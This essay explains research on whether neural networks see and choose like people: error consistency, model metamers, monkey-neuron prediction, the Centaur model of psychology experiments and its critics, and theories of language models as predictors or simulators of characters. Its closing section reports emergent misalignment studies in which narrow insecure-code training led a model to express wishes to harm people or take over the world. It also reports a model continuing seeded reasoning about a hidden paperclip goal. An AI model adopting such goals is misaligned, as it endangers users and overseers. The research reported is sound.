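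Interpreting a κ of 0.4 also requires knowing how consistent people are with each other. Xu, Dickens and colleagues (2026), in *Do Machines Fail Like Humans?*, made this comparison using existing data on how people name distorted pictures. They graded each distortion by how much it reduced people's accuracy, and combined error consistency with a measure of how often two observers give the same wrong answer. No network agreed with people nearly as well as people agreed with one another. The networks that most consistently came closest had learned from pictures together with text.

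The ranking of the other networks depended on how severe the distortion was. Under mild distortions, convolutional networks made more human-like mistakes than vision transformers, a newer design that is often more accurate. Under severe distortions the order reversed, and for some distortions the convolutional networks' error consistency with people fell almost to zero. A network that makes human-like mistakes on slightly unfamiliar pictures may therefore not do so on very unfamiliar ones.

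The networks in that comparison are much less capable than today's language models that accept images. *Evolution of Accuracy and Visual-Cognitive Errors* (2026) finds that these newer models make fewer errors of every type than earlier systems when describing scenes. The one type of error that remains significant suggests that the models sometimes base their descriptions on different parts of the picture than people do.

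### Pictures that match only inside the network

Comparing mistakes reveals little about where in a network the difference from people arises, but a test that uses the network's internal activity can be more specific. Metamers are physically different stimuli that a person can't tell apart, such as two mixtures of wavelengths that look like the same colour. In *Model metamers reveal divergent invariances between biological and artificial neural networks*, Feather, Leclerc and colleagues (2023) constructed metamers for networks and asked people what they saw in them.

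To make one, they gave a network a photograph and recorded the activity A of all the units at a chosen layer. Then they gave it random noise and repeatedly adjusted the pixels, leaving the weights alone, to reduce

‖A − A′‖ / ‖A‖

where A′ is the layer's activity in response to the altered noise. After 24,000 adjustments, the layer responded to the altered noise almost exactly as it had to the photograph. The later layers receive their input from this one, so their activity matched too, and the network gave both images the same label.

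The altered noise can still look nothing like the photograph, because each layer may discard information. A unit that adds the brightness of two pixels gives 8 for 3 and 5, but also for 1 and 7. Some loss is useful, since a cat is still a cat in dimmer light. If a network discards only what people ignore when they name things, people should recognise all its metamers.

Feather and colleagues tested this with about 20 people in each experiment. Each image appeared for 0.3 seconds, and the person chose one of 16 categories, so guesses would be right about 6% of the time. People categorised ordinary photographs correctly about 89% of the time or more. Metamers from the early layers of most networks closely resembled the photographs, and people recognised them too. Recognition declined from layer to layer and was close to guessing at the last layers of all ten standard networks. Many of these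 late metamers looked like noise, though the networks labelled them as accurately as the photographs. Similarly, people could not make out the words in most metamers from the late layers of two networks that recognise spoken words.

The human labels used in training don't explain this, because networks that learned from pictures without labels had equally unrecognisable metamers from their late layers. The networks' preference for texture doesn't explain it either, because training on repainted pictures made no difference.

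In adversarial training, a program looks for a tiny change to each training picture that would make the network mislabel it, and the network has to learn to give the right label anyway. People recognised the metamers of networks trained this way significantly more often, though still less often than photographs. Training with random changes of the same size did not have this effect. The networks' resistance to tiny changes doesn't seem to be the reason, because among 25 adversarially trained networks, the more resistant ones did not have significantly more recognisable metamers. "We don't really know why it has that effect," Feather told MIT Brain and Cognitive Sciences.

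Other networks also generally mislabelled metamers from the late layers of an ordinary ResNet-50. Across 219 layers of various networks, the metamers that other networks recognised were mostly the ones that people recognised. Much of what one network ignores therefore affects the labels given by other networks as well as by people. Feather and colleagues suggest that this is because many different networks would fit the same training pictures. McCoy and colleagues gave a similar explanation for the differences between their 100 runs of BERT.

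People may have peculiarities of their own. Nobody can check this directly, because constructing a metamer for someone would require detailed access to that person's brain. Feather and colleagues reply that some changes to a network's training or design greatly reduce its peculiarities, so a system can recognise things without having many. People could therefore have few, though this isn't evidence that they do.

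The metamers also depend on the search method. *Stretching Beyond the Obvious* (2025) searched differently for images that a network treats as equivalent. The images it found for late layers differed even more from the original photograph than metamers do, but other networks recognised them far more often. Feather's metamers may therefore not be typical of all the images that a layer treats alike. Even so, they show that the network ignores something people don't, because otherwise all its metamers would be recognisable. *Understanding Cross-Model Perceptual Invariances Through Ensemble Metamers* (2025) confirmed that late metamers of single networks are unrecognisable, and found that matching several networks at once produces more recognisable images.

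Passing the metamer test would prove very little, since a network that only copied the picture would pass. Failing it is evidence that a network doesn't match people internally, even if the network predicts brain activity well. At the time of the experiments, three of the networks that failed ranked first, second and fourth on a standard test of how well networks predict the activity of neurons in monkeys' visual systems.

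### Predicting a monkey's neurons

That test, called Brain-Score, mostly uses fitted weighted sums of a network's units to predict brain responses. Researchers usually check such predictions on pictures chosen at random from the same collection as the pictures used for fitting. *Benchmarking Out-of-Distribution Generalization Capabilities of DNN-based Encoding Models* (Madan, Xiao and colleagues, 2024) tested whether the predictions still work for a different kind of picture.

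The researchers recorded the responses of seven macaques to 8,233 photographs, mostly from the inferior temporal cortex, a region important for recognising objects. For the ordinary test, they set aside a random quarter of the pictures. For the harder tests, they set aside the quarter with the highest or lowest value of some simple property, such as contrast or colour saturation. For example, a network might have to predict responses to vivid pictures using weights fitted only on duller ones. The score was the squared correlation between predicted and actual responses, corrected for noise in the recordings.

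All eight networks predicted the neurons less well in the harder tests. When they were tested on pictures with the highest values of a property such as saturation, and those pictures had been left out of the fitting, the networks kept between 20% and 66% of their ordinary score. The lowest figure was for a vision transformer predicting responses to highly saturated pictures, and the highest was for CLIP, a network trained on pictures and text, predicting responses to pictures with a high colour temperature. Predictions tended to be worse the further the test pictures were from the nearest pictures used for fitting.

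The network keeps two-thirds of its score under new conditions, so Madan's claim in Harvard SEAS's *Evaluating how brains generalize* that such a model "breaks down completely" is too strong. The fault may lie in the fitted weights rather than the network, because weights that suit dull pictures may not suit vivid ones. But if the network's units really corresponded to the neurons, the same weights should work for both. The weighted sums in the fly study had a similar weakness.

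One might expect better image networks to be better models of the visual system. For some years they were, but Linsley and colleagues argue that this is no longer true. They used three measurements:

| What they compared | What happened as networks became more accurate |
|---|---|
| Networks' predictions with neurons' responses to whole pictures | The match improved up to about 70% accuracy on ImageNet, then declined |
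| Networks' predictions with neurons' responses to different parts of a picture | The match improved, then declined |
| Parts of a picture that affect a network's answer with parts that people consider important | The match improved, then fell steeply |

The networks explained at most about half of the variation in the neurons' responses to whole pictures. EVA-02, a 2023 network more accurate than people, explained responses to parts of pictures no better than the 2019 network MobileNetV3. The data on what people consider important came from an online game in which players highlighted the parts of a picture that help identify the object. Some accurate networks relied more on backgrounds and even watermarks.

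The trends in these comparisons describe the best-matching networks at each level of accuracy, not the average ones. The newer networks also differ from the older ones in size, design and training data, so their accuracy may not be the reason they match the brain less well. Both neural measurements use fitted weighted sums, which may predict the neurons from information the networks don't use. The highlighting game avoids that problem, but it records what people believe they rely on. Still, the same pattern appeared in all three comparisons. It is compatible with Huh and colleagues' evidence that capable networks grow more alike, because networks can become more similar to one another while becoming less similar to primates.

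### Training on which things people find alike

Linsley and colleagues don't think the decline is inevitable. When they trained networks both to label pictures and to rely on the parts that people had highlighted, the networks matched neurons in the inferior temporal cortex significantly better. Researchers at Google DeepMind and elsewhere have instead tried using people's judgements of which things are alike.

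People see three pictures and choose the odd one out. *Teaching AI to see the world more like we do* (Lampinen and Greff, 2025) gives the example of a fox, a starfish and a cat. Most people choose the starfish, but most image networks choose the cat, because they give more weight to superficial features such as the background colour. To determine a network's choice, researchers calculate which two pictures produce the most similar activity inside the network and take the remaining picture as the odd one out.

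Muttenthaler, Greff and colleagues (2024), in *Aligning Machine and Human Visual Representations across Abstraction Levels*, used a public collection of millions of human choices about sets of three pictures. The collection covers only a few thousand pictures, too few to retrain a large network without making it lose much of what it had learned. So they kept a large network fixed and trained only a small addition, which adjusted the network's similarities between pictures to fit the human choices. This "teacher" then labelled millions of new sets of three pictures from ImageNet, and they trained other networks on those labels. These networks therefore imitated people only indirectly, through an imperfect teacher. It agreed with the human choices 61.7% of the time, when the most that human disagreement allows is about 66.7%.

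Muttenthaler and colleagues collected new human choices of three kinds to test the retrained networks. Random guesses would match people's choices a third of the time.

| Set of three pictures | Networks before retraining | After retraining | Agreement among people |
|---|---|---|---|
| From broadly different categories | 36–57% | 66–69% | 62% |
| From the same category | 46–63% | 59–63% | 66% |
| Two from one category, one from another | 70–94% | up to 93% | 89% |

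The networks could score higher than people did because the tests compared them with the majority choice, which many individuals don't share. The networks improved most on comparisons between broad categories. Before retraining, one network's activity for lizards was close to its activity for some plants and fruits with similar colours, textures or backgrounds. Afterwards, it was closer to its activity for other animals. The networks also became less certain about choices that took people longer. For broad categories, the correlation between a network's uncertainty and people's response times rose from at most 0.18 to about 0.5. Two of Google's language models that accept images, Gemini 2.0 Flash and Gemini 2.5 Pro, did about as well as, or slightly better than, the better networks had before retraining, but clearly worse than the retrained ones.

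Retraining also helped with tasks unrelated to finding the odd one out. When the networks had to learn new categories from a single example of each, accuracy improved in 32 of 40 cases. It also improved when the test pictures showed different subtypes of a category from those in training, and it rose by up to 9.5 percentage points on a collection of natural photographs that networks tend to mislabel. These tests count correct labels, so they don't show whether the networks' remaining mistakes were the ones people make.

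Linsley's and Muttenthaler's results are compatible. Linsley and colleagues saw the decline in networks trained for accuracy, often on more and more pictures from the web, and both teams got a closer match by adding human data other than labels. A label records only a person's final answer. The highlighted regions also show which parts of the picture supported that answer, and the odd-one-out choices show how the person relates one thing to another, so both kinds of data rule out some networks that would fit the labels equally well.

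## Centaur, a language model trained on people's choices in experiments

The image networks imitate people at one task, naming things. Centaur, a language model from the cognitive scientist Marcel Binz and his colleagues, imitates people in 160 psychological experiments, including gambling games, memory tests and category learning. In *A foundation model to predict and capture human cognition*, Binz, Akata and colleagues (2025) claim that Centaur predicts people's choices better than established models, that it also does so in experiments it was not trained on, and that training on choices made its internal activity more like human brain activity. Other researchers have challenged all three claims, and the evidence for the first is by far the strongest.

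### How Centaur learned from experiments

Binz and colleagues collected published data from the 160 experiments and wrote out each participant's session as text. The collection, called Psych-101, contains 10,681,650 choices by 60,092 people. Each transcript begins with the instructions and continues trial by trial. In one category-learning experiment, for example, the text for a trial might record that the participant saw a big black square, pressed C and then learned that R was correct.

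They started from Llama 3.1 70B, a language model from Meta with 70 billion weights. They left these weights alone and added two small matrices, L₁ and L₂, alongside each of the large weight matrices in its layers. With X as the input to such a matrix W, the output becomes

Y = XW + αXL₁L₂

where α sets the strength of the addition. If W has 1,000 rows and 1,000 columns, it contains a million weights. L₁ then has 1,000 rows and eight columns, and L₂ has eight rows and 1,000 columns, so together they contain only 16,000. Training changed only these small matrices, which in Centaur amount to 0.15% of the size of Llama. Nearly everything Centaur has learned about language therefore comes from Llama.

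The loss was the same as in the driving example. The situation was the session so far, and the action was the participant's next choice. The rest of the text didn't count towards the loss, so Centaur learned to predict the participants and not the wording of the experiments. One pass through the data took about five days on a single graphics processor. Further passes made Centaur fit the training data too closely.

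### Predicting new participants

Binz and colleagues trained Centaur on 90% of the participants in each experiment and tested it on the other 10%. Its average loss on their choices was 0.44, compared with 0.58 for the original Llama. This means Centaur typically assigned a probability of 64% to the choice a person made, and Llama assigned it 56%.

They also compared Centaur with 14 established models, most of them sets of equations that describe how people do one kind of task, such as weighing risks or learning from rewards. These models had an average loss of 0.56, and Centaur's loss was lower than theirs in all but one experiment.

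The comparison was somewhat unfair to the established models. Namazova, Brondetta and colleagues (2025), in *Not Yet AlphaFold for the Mind*, point out that researchers usually fit such a model to each person separately and test it on that person's other choices. Binz and colleagues instead fitted one set of parameters to everybody. Centaur also has one set of weights for everybody, but it receives the whole session so far and can infer from it, for example, that the participant rarely changes their mind. This may account for some of Centaur's lead.

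Centaur's size matters little for predicting new participants' choices. In *Small Foundation Models of Human Cognition and Behaviour*, Oh and Gobet (2026) trained 14 smaller language models on Psych-101. One with 0.6 billion weights, less than a hundredth as many as Centaur, predicted new participants as well as their own reproduction of Centaur did, if the added matrices were large enough. Each doubling of the training data helped less than the one before. These models may be close to the limit of what anyone could predict, because people don't always choose the same way in the same situation. Oh and Gobet add that the training method could be limiting the models instead.

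None of this casts doubt on the finding that Centaur predicts new people's choices well in familiar experiments. Other researchers can get the same performance from much smaller networks.

### New stories, new rules and new subjects

Binz and colleagues also tested Centaur on experiments that were not in Psych-101. The first changed only the story of a well-known game, the two-step task. In the usual version, the participant chooses one of two rockets. Each rocket flies to its own planet 70% of the time and to the other rocket's planet the rest of the time. On arrival, the participant chooses one of two aliens, who may give them treasure. Each alien's chance of giving treasure changes slowly, so the participant has to keep learning. Psych-101 contains the rocket version, and the test used a version with magic carpets.

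The second test changed the rules by using a gambling game with three options, whereas those in Psych-101 have two or more than three. The third used logic questions based on the American law school admission test, because Binz and colleagues had deliberately left logical reasoning out of Psych-101.

| Test | Centaur's loss | Llama's loss | Established model's loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| New story (magic carpets) | 0.51 | 0.63 | 0.61 |
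| New rules (three options) | 0.42 | 0.62 | 0.98 |
| New subject (logic questions) | 1.65 | 1.92 | none available |

Centaur did best each time. Its largest lead was over the established model for the three-option game. Binz and colleagues had fitted that model to a two-option game, and it did little better than guessing (a loss of 1.10). But magic carpets and a third option are only small changes from the training data. The logic questions differ more, and Centaur's loss of 1.65 on them means that it typically gave the person's answer a probability of 19%, about the same as an even guess among five options. Training on choices improved Llama's predictions but did not necessarily make them good.

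Binz and colleagues report that Centaur also did well in six further kinds of experiment, including moral dilemmas and economic games, while smaller models did so less consistently. Oh and Gobet also found that larger networks did better when they tested theirs on 18 new experiments from a more recent collection, Psych-201. Their eight most comparable networks had losses between 0.509 and 0.537 on new participants in familiar experiments, and between 0.788 and 1.033 on the new experiments.

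Their results also suggest that training on Psych-101 teaches networks less about new experiments than about familiar ones. In familiar experiments, all 14 of their trained networks beat the study's best language model not trained on Psych-101, but only three did in new experiments. That model was as large as the largest trained network, so the smaller networks were at a disadvantage, though they still beat it in the familiar experiments.

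Namazova and colleagues tested Centaur on the Wisconsin Card Sorting Test, which is not in Psych-101. Participants have to work out from feedback whether to sort cards by colour, shape or number, and the rule changes without warning. A model designed for the test predicted people's choices better than Centaur did. When Centaur took the test itself, it made many more errors than people do, both by sticking to an old rule and by abandoning a correct one.

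Centaur sometimes fails to imitate people because it outperforms them. Psych-101 includes a short-term memory test in which people repeat lists of digits, and Centaur predicted their performance better than the established model did. But Jeffrey Bowers (2025), a cognitive scientist at the University of Bristol, reports that when he and his colleagues varied the length of the lists, Centaur sometimes repeated 256 digits perfectly. People commonly manage about seven, according to Kritik Bakis' *Researchers claim their AI model simulates the human mind* (2025).

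The likely reason is that the whole list stays in Centaur's input, where its attention layers can look up any digit, whereas a person has to remember the digits. A network can learn how often people fail on lists of ordinary length without having their memory limit, and the difference shows only when the list is much longer than those in the record.

Bowers and colleagues also found that Centaur would respond correctly in one millisecond if they asked it to, and that it predicted reaction times very badly. Binz and colleagues had reported success with reaction times, but they estimated the times from how uncertain Centaur's predictions were, because people take longer over a choice when they are less certain. These estimates accounted for 87% of the variation in people's times, compared with 75% when they used Llama. Da Pelo and colleagues object that the uncertainty is calculated from the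 same probabilities that Centaur learned to match to people's choices. The 87% result therefore adds little to the evidence that Centaur predicts choices well.

Centaur generalises to variations on familiar experiments but unevenly to more distant ones, and nobody can yet predict where it will fail. *Zenons Demon and the Denial of Domain-Generality for Transformer-Based Computational Models* (2026) denies that models like Centaur are general at all, which goes further than these results require.

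### Whether Centaur uses the task

Centaur might also predict choices well by continuing the pattern of earlier choices and ignoring the task, since people often repeat themselves or alternate. *Centaur May Have Learned a Shortcut that Explains Away Psychological Tasks* reports that Centaur beat established models even with no task in its input, but did worse than those models on other tasks when the earlier choices were missing.

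Liu and Ding (2025), in *Can Centaur truly simulate human cognition?*, changed the input in three ways, using the four tasks on which Centaur had done best:

- They removed the instructions but kept the account of each trial.
- They removed everything except the participant's choices.
- They replaced the instructions with an order to answer J every time, whatever the rest of the text contained.

With the instructions missing or replaced, Centaur still beat the established models on all four tasks, and it beat Llama on two. With only the choices left, it beat the established models on two tasks. It did significantly better with the original text than under any of the three changes. Liu and Ding conclude that Centaur relies on superficial statistical cues and doesn't truly understand the instructions.

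The false instruction to answer J is weak evidence for this, because the text after it still described a real person who had received the real instructions and often pressed other keys. Anyone trying to predict that person's next choice should disregard the false instruction, since the person plainly wasn't following it. Removing the instructions is also weak evidence, because the account of each trial still reveals much of the task. In one of the four tasks, it describes each tree the participant could plant, the choice and the resulting points.

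The test with only the choices is more informative. It shows that on some tasks a large part of Centaur's lead doesn't depend on the task. Like the model that predicted a courting fly's speed from his own recent movements, Centaur is partly using a real regularity there that the experiment wasn't designed to study.

Live Science asked the Centaur team about Liu and Ding's findings for its article *Can AI really simulate human thinking?* but had received no response by publication. The article quotes Chris Burr of the Alan Turing Institute, who thinks that four tasks are too few to refute the approach but enough "to shift the burden of proof".

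Oh and Gobet have since tested their own networks on about 30 experiments. They kept the form of each sentence but replaced what the participant saw and the feedback they got with uninformative placeholders. This removed 75.7% of what the networks had gained from training and left them doing worse than chance. A network that only continued the pattern of choices would have lost nothing, because the choices were all kept.

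They also shuffled the trials in two experiments. Shuffling made no difference where the trials were independent, but it did where a trial depended on the participant's earlier responses. These networks are smaller than Centaur, and text full of placeholders is unlike anything in their training, which may explain part of the drop. Still, the results make it unlikely that networks trained this way rely on earlier choices alone.

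### Predicting choices and generating behaviour

Binz and colleagues suggest using Centaur to try out experiments before running them with people. To do this, Centaur has to generate whole sessions, with its own earlier choices as input instead of a real participant's. A network can predict single choices well but generate whole sessions badly.

Namazova and colleagues explain the difference with a game in which one of two options pays out 80% of the time and the other 20%, until the two swap halfway through. A participant might choose the first option for 55 trials, notice the change and choose the second for the remaining 45. A very simple model assigns a probability of 98/99 to her repeating her last choice. It is wrong only once in 99 predictions, and its average loss is 0.06, compared with 0.69 for guessing.

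If the same model plays the game by itself, it repeats its own last choice with the same probability, whatever the rewards. In the 50 trials after the swap, it has only a 40% chance of changing its choice even once, and it is just as likely to abandon the better option before the swap. The model cannot learn from rewards. When it was predicting a participant's choices, the participant learned from the rewards, and the model's predictions relied on her latest choice, which reflected what she had learned.

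A perfect predictor would not have this problem. The probability of a whole session is the product of the probabilities of its choices, each given everything before it:

P(c₁, c₂, c₃, …) = P(c₁) · P(c₂ | c₁) · P(c₃ | c₁, c₂) · …

A copy that got each of these probabilities right after every possible history would produce sessions just like people's. But the prediction test covers only histories that people produced, and an error at a rare but important moment hardly affects the average score. When the copy runs on its own choices, it can soon reach a history that no person would have produced, as some researchers think happens to networks trained to imitate drivers.

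Namazova and colleagues had Centaur play the game with the swap 32 times. It adapted only weakly. In some runs it never changed its choice, and in others it seemed to choose at random. The original Llama predicted choices less well than Centaur but adapted more when it played. A standard learning model simulated the "participants" in this comparison, so the result doesn't directly show that Centaur departs from human behaviour.

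Their second test did use human data. In the horizon task, the participant first makes four prescribed choices between two slot machines, then either one or six free choices. People try the machine that looks worse more often when they have six free choices left, because they can use what they learn in later choices. Centaur predicted people's choices about as well as the specialised model. But when it played the task itself, it didn't show this effect, and its choices didn't improve over the six trials as people's do.

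Binz and colleagues had reached the opposite conclusion about the same task. They accept that generating behaviour is a much stronger test than predicting it, and had run their own simulations. In the horizon task, Centaur earned an average reward of 54.1, compared with 52.8 for people, and explored uncertain options to a similar degree. The two research groups used different measures. Centaur could earn about as much as people while making different sequences of choices, but similar exploration is harder to reconcile with the missing effect, and the disagreement remains unresolved.

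In another simulation, Centaur predicted other players' moves in economic games. It was right about 64% of the time when the players were people, but only 35% when they were artificial players whose moves had matching statistics. Human participants had also been worse at predicting the artificial players. Centaur can therefore generate some human-like behaviour, but a researcher couldn't yet rely on it to replace participants in a new experiment.

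### The two-step task and the ascription fallacy

Psychologists use the two-step task to distinguish two ways of learning. A model-free learner repeats whatever led to a reward. A model-based learner also takes into account which rocket usually goes where. The two differ after a rocket has flown to the wrong planet:

| Last flight | Model-free learner's next rocket | Model-based learner's next rocket |
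|---|---|---|
| Usual planet, treasure | Same | Same |
| Usual planet, no treasure | Other | Other |
| Unusual planet, treasure | Same | Other |
| Unusual planet, no treasure | Other | Same |

These are tendencies, since both learners also remember earlier flights. The model-based learner values a rocket by averaging over the planets it might reach. If the best alien on the blue planet gives treasure 40% of the time and the best one on the red planet 60%, the rocket that usually flies to the blue planet is worth

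0.7 × 0.4 + 0.3 × 0.6 = 0.46

and the other rocket is worth 0.54.

Some people behave like one kind of learner, some like the other, and many like a mixture. When Binz and colleagues let Centaur play, its runs showed the same range. Explaining Centaur's choices with the same theory of two ways of learning, only because the behaviour matches, would be what Da Pelo and colleagues call the ascription fallacy. For people, the theory has other support. For instance, overloading someone's working memory makes their choices less model-based. None of the studies of Centaur tried an equivalent intervention on the network.

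Da Pelo and colleagues argue that Centaur works differently from people. They list four features that a human-like player should have and find that Centaur has only one: it retains information between the first choice and the reward. Its memory isn't limited the way a person's is, which fits Bowers's result with digits. They also fault it because its weights don't change during the game and because it doesn't explicitly calculate the value of each rocket.

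The last two points are less convincing. A network can track changing values in its internal activity while its weights stay fixed, and in Marr's terms this could be the same algorithm in a different implementation. Da Pelo and colleagues also didn't look inside Centaur to see whether it carries out the calculation. Their argument shows that nobody has established an internal match, but it doesn't prove a mismatch on these two points.

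Da Pelo and colleagues also tried to show that Centaur's match to people's behaviour is not unusual. They gave a file about the two-step game to five general language models that had not been trained on Psych-101, and compared the models' choices with people's. The losses ranged from 0.54 for Llama 4 Maverick to 0.58 for DeepSeek-R1, not far from Centaur's 0.51 on the magic-carpet version. But the file included the outcomes of the current trial, which no participant could know before choosing. When they removed those outcomes and retested two of the models, the losses rose to 0.669 and 0.688, almost as bad as guessing. They also had to estimate the losses by asking each model for the same choice 150 times, whereas Binz and colleagues could read Centaur's probabilities directly. The experiment therefore doesn't show that an ordinary language model predicts people as well as Centaur does from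 the same information.

Other critics object that even a perfect match would explain nothing. *Not Even Wrong* (2025) argues that Centaur proposes no mechanism of thought, and that the same method could model any behaviour, human or not. *Centaur: A model without a theory*, by Bowers and colleagues, makes a similar complaint but praises Psych-101 as a resource.

Binz and colleagues give an example of how Centaur, which they don't present as a finished theory, might help researchers find one. Participants chose between two products, each rated by four experts of differing reliability. The language model DeepSeek-R1 generated the rule that people pick the product with more positive ratings and consult the best expert only to break a tie. This rule predicted choices less well than Centaur did. Binz and colleagues then looked at the choices where Centaur had the greatest advantage, and found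 that people had sometimes sided with a better expert against the majority. They changed the rule to a weighted mixture of the number of positive ratings and the best expert's rating, and it then predicted choices as well as Centaur did.

So a copy can help researchers find a readable theory of people even if nobody understands how the copy works. Assuming that Centaur itself follows the new rule would repeat the ascription fallacy.

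### Centaur and brain scans

The claim about brain activity rests on two sets of functional magnetic resonance imaging (fMRI) scans, which track the changes in blood flow that accompany nerve cell activity. In the first set, 94 people each made 300 choices in the two-step task, with either the magic-carpet story or an abstract one. Binz and colleagues gave Centaur the same sessions and used weighted sums of its internal activity to predict the activity of each brain region. For each person, they fitted the weights on two of the scan's three parts and tested them on the third.

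Centaur's activity predicted the scans better than Llama's at every layer Da Pelo and colleagues examined, though its lead shrank in the deeper layers. Centaur's highest average correlation was about 0.37, or roughly 14% of the variation. An established model of the task did much worse than either, but it has far fewer internal quantities to combine in a weighted sum.

In the second set, five people read 1,000 six-word sentences. Binz and colleagues mainly wanted to check that training on choices hadn't reduced Llama's existing similarity to brain activity. Centaur's correlation with activity in the brain's language areas was on average 0.007 higher than Llama's. This difference was only just significant overall and not significant for any single layer.

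By this measure, training on choices brought Centaur's activity slightly closer to the brain's. But the method has the same weakness as the fitted weighted sums in the fly and monkey studies. Some of the correlation could also come from simple differences, such as whether the person was choosing or looking at a result. The result falls far short of showing that Centaur and people reach their choices by the same steps.

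Da Pelo and colleagues also tried to reproduce the brain result. They asked three general language models to write down predicted activity in 14 brain regions for each choice in the two-step task. The best model's answers had an average correlation of 0.93 with the scans. As Da Pelo and colleagues acknowledge, this figure isn't comparable with Centaur's 0.37. It measures how well a model's answers capture which regions are more active than others, and the instructions had included an example of typical activity. If the same regions are always the most active, a model could score well by copying the example every time. Copying an example wouldn't improve Centaur's figure, which measures how well Centaur's activity tracks each region's changes from moment to moment.

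## Language models trained on human writing

Language models such as Llama, the model behind Centaur, first learn to predict each token (a word or part of a word) in a huge collection of text from the tokens before it. This stage, called pretraining, uses the same loss as the driving example. People wrote most of the text, so pretraining is imitation learning on a far larger scale than in the experiments with rats, flies or photographs.

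Language models are trained on text from millions of writers rather than one person, along with price lists, computer logs and other text that nobody composed word by word. Some researchers argue that a network can predict all this text without thinking like any of the writers. Others argue that it learns to simulate the writers as characters, and that later training selects one character to talk to users.

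### Text that is easy to write and hard to predict

Eliezer Yudkowsky (2023), in *GPTs are Predictors, not Imitators*, argues against the belief that a network trained on human text can't become more capable than the people who wrote it. GPTs are OpenAI's language models, but the argument applies to any network trained this way:

1. Training rewards a network for giving a high probability to the token that actually came next.
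2. Some text takes much less ability to write than to predict.
3. The loss can therefore keep falling after a network reaches human ability, so training keeps favouring better predictors.
4. Since this task is different from being a person, and harder, it would be surprising if training produced networks that think as people do.

One of Yudkowsky's examples is a list of products of two prime numbers, each followed by the two primes. Suppose someone picks 53 and 71, multiplies them and writes "3,763 = 53 × 71". The writer needs only one multiplication, but the network has to predict 53 after seeing only 3,763. To do that it must find a prime factor of 3,763, which takes sixteen attempts if it tries the primes in order. With primes of several hundred digits, a computer can still do the multiplication in an instant, but recovering the primes from the product is so hard that common forms of encryption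 depend on the difficulty.

Yudkowsky doesn't expect language models to succeed with large primes, but he uses the example to show that a predictor can need more ability than the writer. The same is true of less artificial text. Scientists report the results of an experiment after seeing them, but a network has to predict them from the earlier parts of the paper. When someone makes mistakes, the network has to predict which ones. Yudkowsky compares the network to an actress who knows a person well enough to portray all his mistakes without being as prone to them herself.

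Even nonsense can be hard to predict, because someone who invents a word can write anything. The invented word would add 1.6 to the loss of a network that gave it a probability of 20%, and 11.5 to the loss of one that guessed evenly among 100,000 possibilities. A network would need a great deal of information about the writer to achieve the lower figure.

Critics mostly accept that predicting text can demand more than human ability, but deny that this settles how a network will work. In the comments on *GPTs are Predictors, not Imitators*, Jan Kulveit points out that brains also predict what the senses will deliver next, and that doing this perfectly would be about as hard as predicting text perfectly. Neither people nor networks come close, and both have limited resources, so their behaviour depends on which predictions they can improve with the resources they have. Kulveit thinks that the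 simplest way to predict a person's systematic mistakes is often to emulate the process that causes them, while predicting random mistakes would take far too many resources. Limited resources can therefore make a network either more or less like a person.

Paul Christiano, another commenter, illustrates the problem with a version of rock paper scissors in which you see an encrypted version of your opponent's move in advance. Perfect play would require breaking the encryption. But a network that wins a third of its games is just guessing, so you can't infer how it plays from the difficulty of perfect play.

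Christiano agreed with Yudkowsky that language models probably think in ways very unlike people. But he asked whether a network's most useful thinking is the internal computation it uses to predict human writing, or the reasoning contained in the writing it predicts. For example, a network could predict the outcome of a news story directly, or it could predict what a person would write while reasoning about the story step by step. If the written reasoning leads to better answers, the network has learned useful steps from people, and those steps work for the same reasons as when people take them. Christiano expected each method to be better in some ways and considered the balance between them an empirical question.

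*LLM cognition is probably not human-like*, also from 2023, argues that a predictor need not resemble what it predicts. For example, a programmer can work out what a short program will print without translating it into processor instructions the way a computer does. The post also argues that human-like mistakes are weak evidence of human-like steps, because there are many ways to reach a wrong answer.

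One commenter on the post thinks language models do the same sort of thing as people making snap judgements. The commenter suggests training both a person and a network to predict a sequence that some other process generates, then checking whether they make the same mistakes. This would be a better test than comparing mistakes in writing, because the network would have no human mistakes to copy.

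### Simulating characters

In 2022 the pseudonymous writer janus proposed calling networks trained to predict text "simulators". On this view, the network is like the laws of physics, and the characters in its text are like people who live under those laws. The same laws govern students who fail an exam and students who pass it, so a student's wrong answers are not errors in the laws. Similarly, the same network can produce a fool's answers in one story and an expert's in another. Whether the network works like a person is therefore a separate question from whether the character it simulates behaves like one.

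*The Persona Selection Model* (Marks, Lindsey and Olah, 2026) applies this idea to AI assistants such as Anthropic's Claude. It proposes that a language model learns during pretraining to simulate many characters, or personas, including real people, fictional people and fictional robots. Developers then train the model further on conversations with users. This post-training refines one character, the Assistant, which users mostly interact with.

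According to this model, each training example acts as evidence about what the Assistant is like:

P(character | example) ∝ P(response | request, character) · P(character)

The symbol ∝ means "is proportional to". Suppose a network initially gives a 95% probability to a conscientious Assistant and 5% to a malicious one. Developers then train it on one example in which the Assistant writes code with a security hole.

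| | User didn't ask for a security hole | User asked for one |
|---|---|---|
| Chance that a conscientious Assistant writes it | 1% | 90% |
| Chance that a malicious Assistant writes it | 60% | 90% |
| Probability of a malicious Assistant afterwards | 76% | 5% |

Training on the same insecure code can affect a language model's character differently, depending on what the requests asked for. When Betley and colleagues trained a model to write insecure code in response to ordinary requests, it also began to express a desire to harm people or take over the world. When other researchers changed the requests to ask for insecure code, the model didn't become broadly harmful.

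Training a model on descriptions of an assistant can have the same effect as training it on examples of the assistant's behaviour. Berglund and colleagues trained a model on many versions of the statement that an assistant called Pangolin responds in German. When they told the model to respond as Pangolin, it wrote in German, although they had never trained it on a German reply.

Assistants also describe themselves in ways that make sense only for people. Claude Sonnet 4.5 referred to "our ancestors" when explaining why humans crave sugar, and a Claude model running a vending machine business told a customer that it was wearing a navy blue blazer. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro sometimes expressed panic while playing Pokémon, and its reasoning tended to be worse when it did.

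Some of the borrowed traits come from fiction. Marks and colleagues wrote the start of Claude Opus 4's reasoning, which mentioned hiding a secret goal. The model continued with a goal of making paperclips, a standard example in stories about AI taking over the world. The researchers consider it extremely unlikely that anything in Claude's post-training encouraged that goal.

The strongest evidence comes from features, which are patterns in a network's activity that correspond to recognisable ideas such as secrecy or sarcasm. Most features found before post-training still work afterwards. In OpenAI's GPT-4o, Wang and colleagues found a feature that became more active when narrow training made the model broadly harmful. The harmful behaviour increased when they strengthened the feature and decreased when they weakened it. The feature was also active when the model processed quotations from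 morally questionable characters in ordinary text.

Lu and colleagues found a pattern of network activity that distinguishes the Assistant from other characters. The pattern was already present before post-training, when it seemed to represent helpful, professional human characters. Pushing the activity in the opposite direction made the model stop identifying itself as an AI assistant.

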